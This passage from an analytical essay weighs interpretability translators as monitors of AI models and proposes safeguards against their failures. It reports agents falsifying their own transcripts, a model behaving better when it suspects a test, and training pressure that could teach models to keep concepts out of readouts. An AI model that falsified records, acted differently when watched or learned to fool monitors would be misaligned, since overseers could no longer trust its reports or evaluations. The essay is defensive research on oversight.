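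The pressure can also be indirect. A team might repeat a training run several times, with reasonable changes each time, and release the version with the fewest worrying readouts. This selects for models whose readouts look harmless, even though no one trained on the readouts.

Developers can use readouts in training with less risk if they fix the cause of a problem instead of rewarding readouts that don't show it. For example, readouts led Anthropic's researchers to prompts and replies in mismatched languages, a fault they could correct in the data. Penalizing readouts that mention Russian might train the model to keep the idea of a Russian user out of its readouts, while correcting the data creates no particular pressure to do so.

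### The case for a flawed translator

The main argument for using translators despite these problems is that the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey notes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications.

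A translator that reads activations as the model runs doesn't depend on what the agents leave in the record. But saving every activation isn't practical, so an investigator who arrives later would usually have to recompute them by running the transcript through the model again. If an agent has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations reflect the altered text.

Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who argues that interpretability adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses a lot. This is right, but a translator built from the target model, with a grader from the same family, may be less de-correlated than its advocates expect.

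There is good evidence that looking inside a model can correct a misleading test. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, but it said in more than 80 percent of them that it suspected a test. When researchers steered the model away from that suspicion, some steering directions led to misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, while random directions had no such effect. The model's predecessor had misbehaved in about 11 percent of cases, so the new model was no worse, but the original result of zero was too optimistic.

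This is stronger evidence for using a model's internals than for using translators. Google DeepMind points out that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of research. The researchers also knew what to look for because Sonnet's suspicion had appeared openly in its output.

Translators are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led an oracle to the Russian finding. Anthropic says its researchers read NLA text for recurring themes and try to corroborate what they find before fully trusting it. When a translator is used this way, a false readout mostly wastes time. If one lead in five is real and each takes a day to check, a team finds a real problem about every five days.

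However, this defence applies only when a readout raises a concern. If the translator misses a problem, reviewers have no lead to check, and they can easily start to treat the absence of worrying text as evidence of safety. The risk is greater in a production monitor than in an audit, because people normally look only at the cases the monitor flags.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Each of the following safeguards addresses some of these problems and leaves others open.

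| Safeguard | Main cost | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readout alone clears a model | Extra experiments and slower releases | Over-trust and repeated misses | Where to look for what the translator missed |
| Published error rates | Collecting cases with known answers | Over-trust and poor outside access | Errors shared with whatever supplied the answers |
| Regular tests with planted secrets | New altered copies after each major update | Staleness | Flaws unlike the planted ones |
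| A second reader of different origin | Building and running another tool | Repeated misses | Problems that both readers miss |
| A reader kept out of training decisions | Giving up useful feedback, or paying for two readers | Training pressure | Training against one reader that also misleads the other |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | Staff time and access to private systems | Poor outside access | Dependence on the company's permission |

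The rule against clearing a model on readouts alone is the easiest to adopt, since it requires no new technology. Developers could still delay a release over a worrying readout, but they would have to run behavioural tests even when the readouts were clean. The rule would be harder to follow when a deadline is close and the readouts are the only evidence ready.

Anthropic's use of self-reports shows what published error rates could look like. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation's safety just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Anthropic uses it as one of several layers.

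An outsider can use these figures to estimate how often a flag is correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, then in a million conversations the system would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which conversations to review but not for banning users. However, Zhang and colleagues compare the system with another classifier, so the figures don't count harmful conversations that both miss. The same two rates for a translator-based monitor would be very useful, with the same reservation.

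Planted secrets avoid that problem because the researchers know the right answer, but it is difficult to have enough of them. If a translator finds all of 20 planted secrets, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Showing that it misses less than 1 percent would require it to find all of about 300 secrets. The tests should cover different kinds of flaws, and developers should repeat them after major updates to the target.

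Developers also shouldn't train the translator too hard on such tests. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded an NLA for naming the secret words of six Qwen models. The share of readouts that named the secret word rose from 9 to 36 percent on models it hadn't trained on. But the NLA became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something. Words that suggest concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", became less common by 9 percentage points on average, and by 56 points at the worst token position. This isn't inevitable, since concealment words became more common in a smaller experiment with Gemma.

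A second reader helps most if it can detect things the first can't. Denamganaï found that when an NLA and an activation oracle described the same activation, their descriptions shared only a minority of concepts. Each may have detected something the other missed, or much of the text may have been false, so the disagreement is only a reason to investigate. Another option is to examine single neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned earlier, which suggests that old descriptions of neurons may remain useful after an update.

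Independence can also depend on who owns the tool. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. An acquisition could give Goodfire's researchers better access to OpenAI's models, but their tools would no longer provide an outside check on those models.

Keeping a reader out of training decisions is harder because developers have good reasons to want its feedback; Lindsey's team, for example, wants to catch misalignment as it happens in training. A reasonable compromise would be to use one reader during training and reserve another for the final audit, with its results hidden from the training team. For an NLA, this could roughly double the cost of training the translator. The two readers should also differ in more than their random seeds, since a model that learns to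 make one NLA produce clean text might also succeed with a close copy.

None of these measures lets outsiders verify the results. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of AI, would detect an agent running without permission, and can be trusted. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators with that much access could plant a secret in a copy of a model without telling the team that audits it, then check whether the team finds the secret.
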